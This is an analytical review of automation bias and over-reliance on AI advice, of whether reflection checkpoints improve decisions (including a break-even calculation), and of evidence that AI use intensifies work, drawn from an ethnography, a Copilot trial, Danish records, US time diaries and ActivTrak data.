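# Human Oversight Under AI Workload Creep: Do Reflection Checkpoints Reduce Over-Reliance?

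## Over-reliance, oversight and what a checkpoint must achieve

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person makes after seeing an AI system's recommendation, draft or plan. For example, a radiologist reading a mammogram may see an AI-suggested BI-RADS category next to the images. BI-RADS is the scale radiologists use to record how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologist can adopt the suggestion or enter a different category, and is responsible for the report either way.

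The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Because the researchers chose the simulation's error rate, these figures don't predict performance in a hospital, but they do show how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence trained people who have the evidence in front of them.

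Putting a person in the radiologist's position is a form of human oversight, in which a person can understand, question, change or stop what an AI system recommends or does. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as people monitoring a system and intervening to reduce risk, and they consider it effective if harm becomes less likely or less severe. A person's presence alone is therefore little evidence that oversight works. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), adds that a decision is in effect automated when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it.

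Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied it in airline cockpits and tied it to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid missed it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

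*Automation*, Skitka's report for the US space agency NASA, describes both errors in an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid stayed silent on 6 of 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, against 0.18 for students working without it. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. The students knew that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not, yet they followed the aid an average of 3.92 times out of six. They also underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. Across all 100 events, the students with the aid still did better, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7.

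A reflection checkpoint is any structured pause in which a person must think, answer or write something before a decision is final. The radiologist might have to enter a category before seeing the suggestion, or write down one reason it could be wrong. Interest in these pauses has grown because people who work with AI often take on more tasks, and then have more AI output to judge in the same hours. But Skitka's totals suggest that people gain a good deal by following an aid that is usually right, so they can lose some of that gain if a pause makes them more sceptical.

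### Four outcomes

If advice is either right or wrong, and a person either accepts or rejects it, four outcomes are possible. Over-reliance is accepting AI output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance is accepting right output and rejecting wrong output. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress that appropriate reliance requires people to tell right output from wrong. All three terms describe behavior, whereas trust is an attitude. People can doubt an aid and still follow it, as Skitka's students did.

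Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) counted all four outcomes in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They showed 240 people used-car listings with an AI verdict on whether the asking price was reasonable or too high, and chose the listings so that the verdict was right exactly 75% of the time. The table gives each outcome as a share of all decisions.

| | AI advice right (75%) | AI advice wrong (25%) |
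|---|---|---|
| **Person accepts** | Correct decision: 54.2% | Over-reliance: 15.3% |
| **Person rejects** | Under-reliance: 20.8% | Correct decision: 9.7% |

The participants decided correctly in 63.9% of cases. If they had accepted every AI verdict without looking at the cars, they would have scored 75%. When they overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to reject a correct verdict as to fix a wrong one.

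The table assumes only two possible answers, so that rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one, but a radiologist who rejects a wrong BI-RADS category can still choose another wrong one. It also counts people as over-reliant even if they would have made the same mistake alone. To identify such cases, researchers in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recorded participants' own answers before showing them the AI's. With chatbots, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, a long text can be partly right, and users take some of it and leave the rest over several rounds of conversation. The table's four outcomes then apply at best to single claims or steps.

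### Why a fall in acceptance is not enough

A checkpoint can make people accept AI advice less often without improving their decisions. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show why the acceptance rate is not enough to judge decision quality. For example, two people might each accept 70% of an AI's ten recommendations, seven of which are right. The person who accepts the seven right ones scores 100%, while the person who accepts all three wrong ones also rejects three right ones and scores 40%.

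Suppose the person cannot tell right advice from wrong. Accepting everything gives a score of 70%. If a checkpoint leads this person to reject three recommendations in ten at random, the expected score drops to 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Over-reliance also falls, from 30% of all decisions to 21%, so a study that reported only over-reliance would show an improvement. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that when an AI is right 90% of the time, anyone who accepts less than 80% of its advice is certain to do worse than the AI alone, however well they choose what to reject.

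Real data show the same trade-off. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed five public experiments. In one about art, the participants who held up best against misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct. Mishra and colleagues found the same trade-off when they compared versions of their car-price screen. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict, while another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with explanations for each. The group with the plain screen rejected more of the wrong advice (43.8% against 35.4%), but it accepted less of the right advice (67.8% against 77.4%) and was less accurate overall (61.8% against 66.9%). Neither group was noticeably better at telling good advice from bad. The group with the fuller screen was more accurate because it agreed with the AI more often and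 the AI was usually right.

### The break-even condition

How much right advice can a checkpoint afford to lose? Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI is right. Suppose that a checkpoint raises the rate of correct decisions by *g* when the AI is wrong, and lowers it by *l* when the AI is right. The change in overall accuracy is then

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pl*

and the checkpoint improves accuracy only if (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *pl*. Put another way, *g* must be more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times as large as *l*. The point at which the two sides are equal is the break-even condition.

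With *p* = 0.75, as in the car-price experiment, *g* must exceed 3 times *l*. A checkpoint that moved people from the behaviour seen with the fuller screen to that seen with the plain one would gain 8.4 percentage points on wrong advice and lose 9.6 on right advice. It would need a gain of 28.8 points to break even.

With *p* = 0.95, *g* must exceed 19 times *l*. In 1,000 decisions, the AI is right 950 times and wrong 50 times. If the checkpoint leads people to reject just 2% of the right advice, it adds 19 errors and must catch an extra 19 of the 50 wrong recommendations to offset them. *g* is also limited by how much wrong advice people already reject. If they reject 44%, they can improve by at most 56 points, so at *p* = 0.95 even a checkpoint that caught every remaining error would lower accuracy if it reduced acceptance of right advice by more than about 3 points.

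Better AI therefore makes the condition harder to meet. Ibrahim and colleagues also expect the remaining errors to become harder to spot because the output around them is more convincing. That would reduce *g* as the required ratio rises. But the condition depends on *p* only among the decisions where the checkpoint appears. A pause that fails the condition across all of a radiologist's cases might meet it on a subset where the AI often errs.

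The analysis so far weights all errors equally. Let *k* be the harm from accepting wrong advice divided by the harm from rejecting right advice. The checkpoint then reduces total harm if *k*(1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *pl*. For this to hold, the gain *g* must be greater than *l* multiplied by the factor in the table.

| AI right in | Equal costs (*k* = 1) | *k* = 5 | *k* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
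| 75% of cases | 3 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 95% of cases | 19 | 3.8 | 0.95 |
| 99% of cases | 99 | 19.8 | 4.95 |

If accepting wrong advice is 20 times as harmful as rejecting right advice, a checkpoint can have a net benefit at 95% AI accuracy even when *g* is slightly smaller than *l*. The imaginary checkpoint in the car-price example would have a net benefit once *k* passed about 3.4. Schoeffer and colleagues account for this difference in harm with a score that penalises accepting wrong advice more heavily than rejecting right advice.

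That weighting does not suit every decision, however. Gaube and colleagues use the example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. If the tool wrongly reports a bleed and the clinician accepts it, the patient may undergo an unnecessary intervention. If the tool rightly reports a bleed and the clinician rejects it, the patient may go untreated. For these scans, *k* is probably well below 1. The balance is reversed when the tool reports a clear scan, because accepting a wrong report may leave a bleed untreated. The same checkpoint could therefore help with scans the tool reports as clear and do harm with those it flags.

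*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also scores reliance by its payoffs, and divides the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from accepting the AI's predictions too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from accepting them in the wrong cases. When this method was applied to an earlier experiment, reliance loss was similar whether people saw a heatmap explaining the AI's prediction or a statement of its accuracy, but discrimination loss was smaller with the accuracy statement. To do more than make people warier, a checkpoint has to improve their judgment of which predictions to accept.

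### Fast and slow thinking

Most checkpoints rest on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking that takes effort (System 2). System 1 relies on shortcuts that usually work. On this view, automation bias is one of those shortcuts, and the remedy is to make people switch to System 2 at the right moment. A cognitive forcing function is a feature of a procedure or interface that interrupts quick judgement and makes the person reason before going on. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tests such functions in AI-assisted decisions and lists checklists, diagnostic time-outs and deliberately slowed decisions as examples from medicine. It contrasts them with teaching people about bias in advance, which seems to help less. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states that automation bias affects experts as well as novices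 and that training or instructions cannot prevent it.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers a different account: people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and a forcing function works by changing the effort involved. An interruption may be enough to end over-reliance if it is a lapse into fast thinking. But if over-reliance is a reasonable way to save effort, people with too much to do will also look for the easiest way through the checkpoint.

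Slow thinking also cannot supply knowledge that a person lacks. Mishra and colleagues made every participant spend at least 20 seconds on each used-car listing, and their accuracy still fell well short of the AI's. Because no one was allowed to go faster, the experiment cannot show whether the wait helped, but it did not make up for participants' limited knowledge of used-car prices.

### Three links from AI use to a useful pause

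The argument for checkpoints as a remedy for overloaded workers has three links, and each could fail while the others held.

The concern that workload creep weakens human oversight assumes that AI use increases workload. In *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, Ranganathan and Ye report that this happened at one technology company. They call the gradual increase workload creep and suggest that it can weaken decision-making.

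The argument holds only if workload increases over-reliance. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch a decision aid's errors when the aid has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift. That fits the argument, but a hurried person might also skip the AI's advice, which would be under-reliance.

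Finally, a checkpoint has to reduce over-reliance enough to meet the break-even condition, and it has to do so among people who are short of time. Ranganathan and Ye propose a pause before major decisions but did not test one, so the evidence on this point has to come from other settings, many of them experiments whose participants had no backlog. The break-even condition also leaves out the time the checkpoint takes, and two minutes of reflection on each of thirty decisions a day adds an hour of work.

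## A technology company where AI made work grow

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of UC Berkeley's Haas School of Business, studied workload creep at a US technology company with about 200 employees. Their article, *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, appeared in the *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026. The company paid for commercial AI subscriptions and let employees choose whether to use them.

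The study was an ethnography, in which researchers spend a long time among people to learn how they live or work. From April to December 2025, Ranganathan and Ye observed the company in person two days a week and followed its internal communication channels. They also drew on more than 40 interviews across engineering, product, design, research and operations. If each interview was with a different person, the interviews covered about a fifth of the staff.

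Ye told Laura Counts, of the Haas School, that the two researchers began without a fixed hypothesis about whether AI adds to work or reduces it. In the interviews, Ye asked people to describe their working routines and what had changed since AI arrived. They talked about what they now attempted that they would not have before, how they divided their time, and how they felt at the end of the day.

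### Three ways the work grew

Ranganathan and Ye call the first change "task expansion". AI filled gaps in people's knowledge, so they took on work that had belonged to someone else. Product managers and designers began writing code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. Others attempted work they would once have outsourced, put off or avoided. Workers liked depending less on colleagues and getting immediate feedback, and they described what they were doing as "just trying things". But these experiments widened their jobs, and they absorbed work that the company might otherwise have hired someone to do.

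Some of the extra work fell to engineers, who spent more time reviewing, correcting and guiding work that colleagues had produced with AI. Some of those colleagues were "vibe-coding", which means describing a program to an AI tool and letting it write the code. The engineers coached them and finished their pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that someone reviews before they are added. Much of this help took place in chat threads or quick conversations at a desk, in addition to formal code review.

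This extra review is the part of the study most relevant to human oversight. A product manager who accepts AI-written code may be unable to tell whether it is right, in which case an engineer has to check it. AI can quickly increase the number of people who produce code without increasing the number who can judge it. If five colleagues each start sending an engineer two AI-written changes a week, the engineer has ten more changes to judge every week, even if the engineer's own use of AI stays the same.

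The engineers also found and corrected faults in the code, which suggests that oversight was working to some extent. Ranganathan and Ye do not report how many faults the engineers missed, or whether they read each change less carefully as the number of changes rose.

The second change was that the line between work and rest blurred. AI made it easy to start a task, so people fitted small pieces of work into what had been breaks. They sent prompts at lunch, in meetings and while files loaded. Some sent one last prompt before leaving their desks so that the AI could work while they were away. Prompting felt more like chatting than work, and it spread into evenings and early mornings. Some workers realised only in hindsight that their breaks no longer refreshed them.

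People also did more things at once. They wrote code by hand while AI generated another version, or ran several AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) in parallel. They revived long-postponed projects because AI could handle them in the background. Workers felt they had a partner and were making progress, but they kept switching their attention to check AI output, and their open tasks piled up. Many said they were doing more at once and felt more pressure than before they used AI.

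### How the growth fed on itself

Ranganathan and Ye argue that these changes formed a self-reinforcing cycle:

1. AI speeds up some tasks.
2. People come to expect faster work.
3. Workers rely on AI more.
4. With more help from AI, they attempt a wider range of tasks.
5. The wider range adds to the amount of work and packs it more densely into the day.

People with fuller days then have more reason to hand tasks to AI, and the cycle can start again. For example, a designer might use AI to build a prototype in a day instead of waiting a week for an engineer. If the team comes to expect that speed, the designer will probably use AI for the next prototype too, and may soon build them for other teams.

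Expectations at this company rose mainly because people saw how much their colleagues were getting done, and less because of explicit demands. Ye told Counts that what had been extra effort became standard performance. Elsewhere, managers have applied the pressure directly. In *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a study of software professionals, one participant reported that bosses now expected everything faster and were assigning more work with less time to do it. Another had taken over data science work after AI-related layoffs. The remedy depends on the source of the pressure, because a team can agree to slow down when the pressure comes from colleagues but not when a manager sets the deadline.

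In the third step, relying on AI means using it more often and for more of the work, which is not the same as over-reliance. But even if people judge the output as well as before, more mistakes will get through as the amount of output grows. A worker who accepts one wrong result for every 50 checked will accept two a week when checking 100 a week, and four when checking 200.

### What one company can show

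An ethnography is a good way to find out how a change happens. Ranganathan and Ye could watch people send prompts during meetings and follow an AI-written change from a designer to the engineer who had to fix it. A survey of hours worked would probably have missed the quick conversations at engineers' desks. Because the company did not require anyone to use AI, the study also shows that work can grow without an order from management.

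The study is much weaker evidence of how large or how common the effect is. Ranganathan and Ye write that AI tools "consistently" intensified work, but they had no comparison group of similar employees without AI, so a product launch or a hiring freeze in the same months could also have made people busier. Their evidence on how people worked before AI comes largely from workers' memories, and they give no counts of tasks, hours or errors. One engineer told them that people with AI "just work the same amount or even more", which leaves open whether a typical employee's hours rose at all. Studies of recorded working time can address that question better.

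Ranganathan and Ye described the research as still in progress when they published the article, and they do not seem to have published a full paper since. *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (Tech Times UK, November 2026) still presented the Berkeley research alongside newer figures on working hours. Without a full paper, other researchers can't check how Ranganathan and Ye chose their interviewees, or how many people described each change and how many described the opposite.

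Other studies suggest that the company was not unique, at least among people who make software. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) reports what developers said AI had changed about the pace and scope of their work. In 45% of responses, they described doing familiar work faster. In another 36.9%, they described work that AI had made feasible, which they had previously lacked the skills or time to do or had not considered worth the effort. This resembles task expansion. A further 12.4% described new work created by AI, such as directing agents and setting standards for them. These figures are shares of survey responses and do not show how much time the new tasks took.

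The evidence on total workload is less clear. In *The Illusion of Relief*, Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues (2026) analysed questionnaires from 44 software practitioners in nine organisations. The practitioners reported saving time but spending effort on writing prompts, supplying context, and reviewing, correcting and integrating the output. Dasanayake and colleagues conclude that AI shifted mental work towards oversight, but they could not determine whether the total rose or fell. Some participants in *Technostress in the Age of AI* said that AI made their work easier. The shift towards checking therefore has broader support than the claim that AI always adds to work.

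People might also work more for a while and then stop for economic reasons. In *What if AI just makes us work harder?*, the *Financial Times* columnist Tim Harford (2026) considers a freelance programmer who can now do ten hours' work in two. The programmer might work less, having already earned enough (the income effect), or work more, because each hour now brings in more (the substitution effect). Early users may also be hurrying to profit from their advantage before everyone else has it. Employees who expect AI to replace most of their team have a reason to show that they can produce more than their colleagues. All three explanations fit what Ranganathan and Ye saw, but the first two depend on pay and prices that may change as more people use AI.

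The findings may not carry over to other kinds of job, either. Gizmodo's *Researchers Studied Work Habits in a Heavily AI-Pilled Workplace. They Sound Hellish* gives the examples of a hospital receptionist and a school administrator, who might have little wish to build their own software or take over a colleague's role. The article also suggests that the workers may have only felt more productive. Ranganathan and Ye did not measure output in a way that could settle this. But even if the workers were no more productive, the added load would still be real, since engineers have to review useless code too.

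### Whether judgement suffered

Ranganathan and Ye warn that workload creep can lead to fatigue, burnout and weaker decisions, and that overwork can make errors more likely. They base these warnings on the strain that workers described. Later accounts state these possible effects more firmly. For example, Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, reports that the added workload at the company led to more burnout and made work less efficient in the long run.

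To show that decisions got worse, the researchers would have needed to measure decision quality. They could have counted the bugs that engineers found after merging AI-written changes, and checked whether bugs became more common as each engineer's review load grew. Or they could have planted known faults in some changes and recorded how many the engineers caught. If some of those changes had been written without AI, the researchers could also have distinguished over-reliance from ordinary mistakes.

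Rogelberg also describes a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey of 1,488 full-time US workers. When their work with AI required a lot of oversight, respondents reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Some said they were making more small mistakes. These results are self-reported, and they do not establish that overseeing AI caused the fatigue, because demanding jobs may involve both more AI oversight and more exhaustion. They do suggest that checking AI output is itself tiring, which would be a problem for any remedy that requires more checking.

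### The proposed AI practice

Ranganathan and Ye don't think employees can solve the problem by restraining themselves. They want companies to develop an "AI practice", a set of norms and routines for how to use AI, when to stop, and how far work should expand as AI makes more possible. It has three parts.

Intentional pauses are short, protected periods in which people reconsider assumptions, take in information or check that the work is still going in the right direction. Ranganathan and Ye spell out only one example, the decision pause, which requires one counterargument and one explicit link to the organisation's goals before a major decision is final. They expect this to widen people's attention enough to guard against drift.

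Sequencing means controlling when work moves forward. A team might batch non-urgent notifications, hold updates until a natural break, and set aside uninterrupted periods. People would then check AI output at planned times instead of whenever an agent finishes. Human grounding means protecting time for people to talk to each other, through check-ins or shared reflection. Ranganathan and Ye argue that AI gives a single, synthesised perspective, and that creative work benefits from several human ones.

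The decision pause has two parts, and only the first, finding a counterargument, is aimed at wrong AI output. It may lead someone to notice a faulty assumption in an AI-written plan. The second part, linking the decision to company goals, tests whether the work is worth doing, but a plan can serve those goals and rest on a false figure. This part might still limit workload creep if people dropped projects they couldn't justify. In the interview with Counts, Ye describes the pause as a moment to raise a counterargument *or* link the choice to goals. A company that followed this looser version could skip the counterargument, which is the part that bears on over-reliance.

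Ranganathan and Ye also do not define a major decision or say who should write the counterargument. A busy employee could satisfy the rule without any thought by asking the AI for one and pasting it in. Arguing against a decision also may not involve questioning the AI's contribution to it. For example, a manager deciding whether to enter a new market could object that the timing is poor and never check the AI's estimate of the market's size. Experiments that have people check a plan's assumptions test a more focused version of the idea.

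Restricting the pause to major decisions also fits poorly with the study's findings. Workload creep at the company built up through small things, such as a prompt at lunch, a half-finished pull request, or a colleague's question in a chat thread. Few engineers would call approving one code change a major decision, so the pause would rarely apply to the extra reviewing they had taken on. Sequencing suits that problem better because an engineer could review colleagues' changes together at a set time.

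Mandy Brown (2026), who blogs about work and technology, objects that the idea of protective shared practices obscures why AI's design patterns exist, who made them and what they are meant to do. A company rule about pausing would not change a chat interface that makes the next prompt effortless. Harford suggests pausing before turning to the AI, to plan what to ask it and block out time without it. That could reduce the amount of output people have to judge, whereas a decision pause comes when the output already exists.

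### Would pauses slow work down?

Ranganathan and Ye predict that pauses "would not slow work overall" because pausing would prevent overload from building up, but this is untested. Ye told Counts, more modestly, that the intention is not to slow innovation.

The prediction could be right if pauses prevent enough rework. Suppose each pause takes five minutes and each mistake it catches would have taken two hours to fix. Pauses then save time only if they catch a mistake in more than one in 24 decisions, or about 4.2%. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and people already catch 44% of its errors without a pause, only 2.8% of decisions contain an error that a pause could catch. Pauses would therefore take more time than they saved, even if they caught every one of those errors.

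If each mistake would instead waste two eight-hour days, the pause saves time overall if it catches a mistake in more than one decision in 192. That is under a fifth of the errors people would otherwise miss. In both cases, the pause must catch more mistakes if people also spend time redoing work that was already right. On these assumptions, the claim is plausible for a few large decisions and implausible for routine ones.

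Pauses might also save time indirectly, by leaving people less tired and less inclined to start projects they can't finish. Ranganathan and Ye seem to have this benefit in mind, and it would not show up in a count of corrected mistakes. To test for it, a company could introduce the pause in some teams but not others, then compare finished work, errors and hours over several months. It would also have to check that people were using the pause to think. Employees at the company Ranganathan and Ye studied were already writing another prompt while they waited for a file to load, and they could do the same during five minutes set aside for reflection.

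## What records of working time show

Workload creep at one 200-person technology company might reflect its staff, its culture or a busy year. Larger studies can test whether it happens elsewhere, and several use records of working time, which do not depend on people's memories. The two with the strongest designs found no sign that AI lengthened the working week, but another, from a company that sells monitoring software, reports that AI users have workdays up to 90 minutes longer than non-users.

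### A randomised trial of Microsoft's Copilot

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at 66 large firms that randomly gave half of 7,137 office workers a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot. People who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, for example in ambition or workload. Random assignment made ambitious or overloaded people equally likely to be in either group, so a lasting difference between the groups probably came from the tool.

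The trial ran between September 2023 and October 2024. At that time, Copilot could summarise emails and meetings, answer questions about them, and draft text. It responded to prompts and, unlike later agents, did not carry out long tasks by itself.

Before the trial, participants spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. A Copilot licence reduced that by 1.3 hours on average, counting people who rarely or never used it. For those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, Dillon and colleagues first estimated a reduction of 3.6 hours. That estimate assumes that only these regular users saved time, so it is too high if occasional users did too. In the latest version of the paper, they estimate that workers who used the tool saved about two hours a week. Licence holders also spent about 18 minutes less a week on email outside regular hours.

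Dillon and colleagues detected no shift in the quantity or mix of tasks among people with Copilot, though workload creep should have filled the freed time with other work. People with Copilot spent about as long in meetings and in Word as before, answered about as many email threads, and completed about as many documents.

But the trial could easily have missed such a shift. The estimate for documents is imprecise because fewer than half of the participants used Word regularly. Judging by its standard error, licence holders could have completed up to about 10% more documents. The researchers had usage logs from Microsoft's own applications and did not see the content of any work, so they would not have known if a product manager had started writing code or spent the evening with ChatGPT. They also did not measure total working hours. Regular users gained almost four hours a week of "concentration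 time", but this means any stretch of at least 30 minutes in the working day without email, which people may have spent thinking or prompting another chatbot.

The design also made it unlikely that people would work faster because they saw how much their colleagues were getting done, which is the process Ranganathan and Ye describe. The typical participant had only one close colleague with a Copilot licence, and a team's idea of a normal day's output is unlikely to change when one or two members have a new tool. Dillon and colleagues looked for larger effects among people with more licensed colleagues and found no significant differences, but even in that group only 37% of close colleagues had access on average.

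Averages can also hide opposite changes. In *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper covering more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms, Dillon, Jaffe, Peng and Cambon found that Copilot users spent significantly less time in meetings at some firms and significantly more at an equal number of others. A tool that speeds up note-taking can shorten meetings or encourage people to hold more of them. Some firms may therefore have had workload creep while workloads fell at others.

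Microsoft has an interest in these results because it sells Copilot. It also employs three of the main paper's four authors and recruited the firms through its marketing team. Randomisation limits how far that interest could distort the comparison, but it does not make the firms typical, because all of them had volunteered to adopt the tool early.

### New tasks but unchanged hours in Denmark

The Danish evidence covers total hours and a much wider range of employers. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) combines a survey of about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces with official records of each person's earnings and hours. The researchers chose 11 occupations in which chatbots were likely to have the earliest and strongest effects, including teachers, software developers, journalists and office clerks. By late 2024, 64% of these workers had used a chatbot for work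 and 16% used one daily.

Chatbot use was not randomly assigned, so Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences. They measured how users' hours changed after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and subtracted the change among non-users in the same occupation, adjusting for age, sex and experience. This removes any constant gap in hours that already existed between the groups. The method assumes that, without chatbots, both groups' hours would have changed by the same amount.

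Chatbot users' recorded hours did not change measurably, and the estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2%, or 48 minutes in a 40-hour week. The result held for daily users. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not change measurably either.

Some users' tasks did change. At workplaces that didn't encourage chatbot use or provide chatbots or training, 8% of users said chatbots had brought them new tasks, and another 5% said they were doing more of their existing ones. Where employers took such steps, the share with new tasks rose to about 17%. Most users reported no new tasks, though these tasks appeared in all 11 occupations and Humlum and Vestergaard call them widespread.

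About 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI output or making sure that its use met ethical and legal standards. If each person described one new task, at most about 6% of users at the more active workplaces had taken on this kind of oversight work. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported extra work because of them, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' AI use. Like the engineers who had to fix colleagues' AI-written code, these teachers were checking output that others had chosen to generate.

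Users in the survey estimated that chatbots saved them about 3% of their working hours, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. Of those who saved any time, 85% spent some of it on other work tasks, and fewer than 10% used it for more breaks or leisure. People could therefore fit more work into the same hours.

However, official records contain only the hours that employers report, which for salaried staff may be close to their contracted hours. Someone who sends prompts during lunch or checks an agent's work at nine in the evening probably adds nothing to the official total. The Danish result is therefore good evidence against a large rise in paid hours but much weaker evidence about unpaid hours.

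### Longer days in American time diaries

Time diaries can capture unpaid work. In the American Time Use Survey, a government study, people account for the previous day in 15-minute intervals, including any work they did at home. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) analysed diaries that about 124,000 people outside the technology sector completed between 2004 and 2023. They scored each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing descriptions of its tasks with the text of AI patents.

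After ChatGPT's release, people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure was associated with 3.75 more hours of work a week. The increase was larger in occupations where AI complements human work and in regions where people searched Google for AI more often. Both patterns are consistent with AI causing the increase.

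However, people in exposed occupations do not necessarily use AI, and the diaries do not record whether they did. The diaries also contain only about a year of data after ChatGPT appeared, and an increase of 3.75 hours a week seems too large for AI alone to have caused so early. Dillon and colleagues cite a survey in which 24% of US workers were using generative AI at work by August 2024. Even if half of the people in the more exposed occupation had been using it in 2023, and nobody in the less exposed one, each user would have had to work 7.5 more hours a week to account for the increase. Something else probably contributed, such as changes in office work after the pandemic.

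Jiang and colleagues do not attribute the longer days to chatbot use alone. Over the full two decades, the same increase in exposure to AI of any kind was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week, and about half of that remained when they compared people within the same occupation. They suggest that AI makes an hour of work more valuable and workers easier to monitor. During the move to remote work in 2020, hours rose more in jobs with greater exposure to AI monitoring. Hours also rose more where a few employers dominated hiring, or where strong competition between firms passed productivity gains on to customers, because workers in those conditions have less power to turn the gains into free time.

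The Danish figures make it less convincing that exposure to AI generally lengthens working hours. The 11 exposed occupations accounted for about 20% of all hours worked in Denmark both before and after ChatGPT arrived. The American and Danish results could both be right if the additional American work was unpaid, or if Danish workers are better able to refuse extra work. The remedy depends on which explanation is correct, because a pause before decisions would not strengthen workers' bargaining power.

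### What monitoring software recorded

The largest reported effects come from ActivTrak, which sells software that records what employees do on their computers. ActivTrak's *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026), released in March, summarises data on 163,638 employees at 1,111 organisations from 2023 to 2025. For 10,584 of those employees, ActivTrak compared activity in the 180 days before and the 180 days after they started using AI. Time spent on email rose by 104%, time in chat and messaging by 145%, and time in business management software by 94%. Every category it measured rose by at least 27%. According to Fortune (2026), the full report calls the data "unambiguous: AI does not reduce workloads".

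Comparing the same people before and after they start using AI holds each person's habits and abilities roughly constant, which comparing users with non-users does not. But people often start using a new tool when something else changes. An employee who has just joined a big project will probably send more messages and may also try AI for the first time. The larger workload would then have led to the AI use, which is called reverse causation. ActivTrak did compare users with non-users on daily focus time, which fell by 9%, or 23 minutes, among users and barely changed among non-users. That comparison guards against changes that affected everyone, but not against changes that mainly affected users, such as joining a big project.

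The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the length of a normal workday. If the measured categories had filled most of an eight-hour day, a rise of at least 27% in each would have added more than two hours. Yet across all the employees in the report, the average workday fell by 2%, from 8 hours 53 minutes to 8 hours 44 minutes. Perhaps the categories originally took up so little of the day that doubling them added only a few minutes. The people who adopted AI may also have differed from the average employee.

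Other results in the same report point to a fuller workday. ActivTrak found that productive time rose by 19 minutes to 6 hours 36 minutes per day, or from about 71% of the workday to about 76%. Multitasking increased by 12%, and people who worked on Saturdays put in 46% more productive time. These figures combine AI users and non-users over three years, so AI may have had little to do with the changes.

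In ActivTrak's data, time spent on email doubled after people adopted AI, but in the Copilot trial, a Copilot licence reduced it. Different tools could explain part of this, since Copilot worked inside the email program and most people in ActivTrak's data used ChatGPT. The trial should carry more weight because it is much better evidence of cause and effect.

ActivTrak's second analysis compared AI users with non-users. Between April and September 2026, workdays averaged 7.6 hours for non-users at 467 companies and from 8.4 to 9.1 hours for AI users, according to PCWPlus' *Egy tanulmány szerint több időt tölt munkával, aki rendszeresen AI-t használ*, a Hungarian news report from November. The headline of ActivTrak's *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026) gives the largest gap, which Wilkins (2026), in *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per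 Day*, attributes to heavy users.

Selection could produce a gap of this size even if AI had no effect on anyone's hours. People who use AI heavily may be managers, specialists or ambitious juniors who would work long days anyway. Non-users may include part-time staff and people who do much of their job away from a computer. In the Danish data, chatbot users whose employers encouraged the tools earned about 9% more than comparable non-users. In a single snapshot of earnings, chatbots would have appeared to raise pay substantially, but the whole gap predated ChatGPT.

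The group of non-users has also changed. A year and a half earlier, ActivTrak (2025) had reported that AI users' days were only 8 minutes longer than non-users'. The share of employees using AI rose from 58% at that time to 80% by the March 2026 report. Newer AI tools may have lengthened users' days. But the remaining non-users are also more likely to have unusual jobs or short schedules, which would widen the gap even if users' days had stayed the same.

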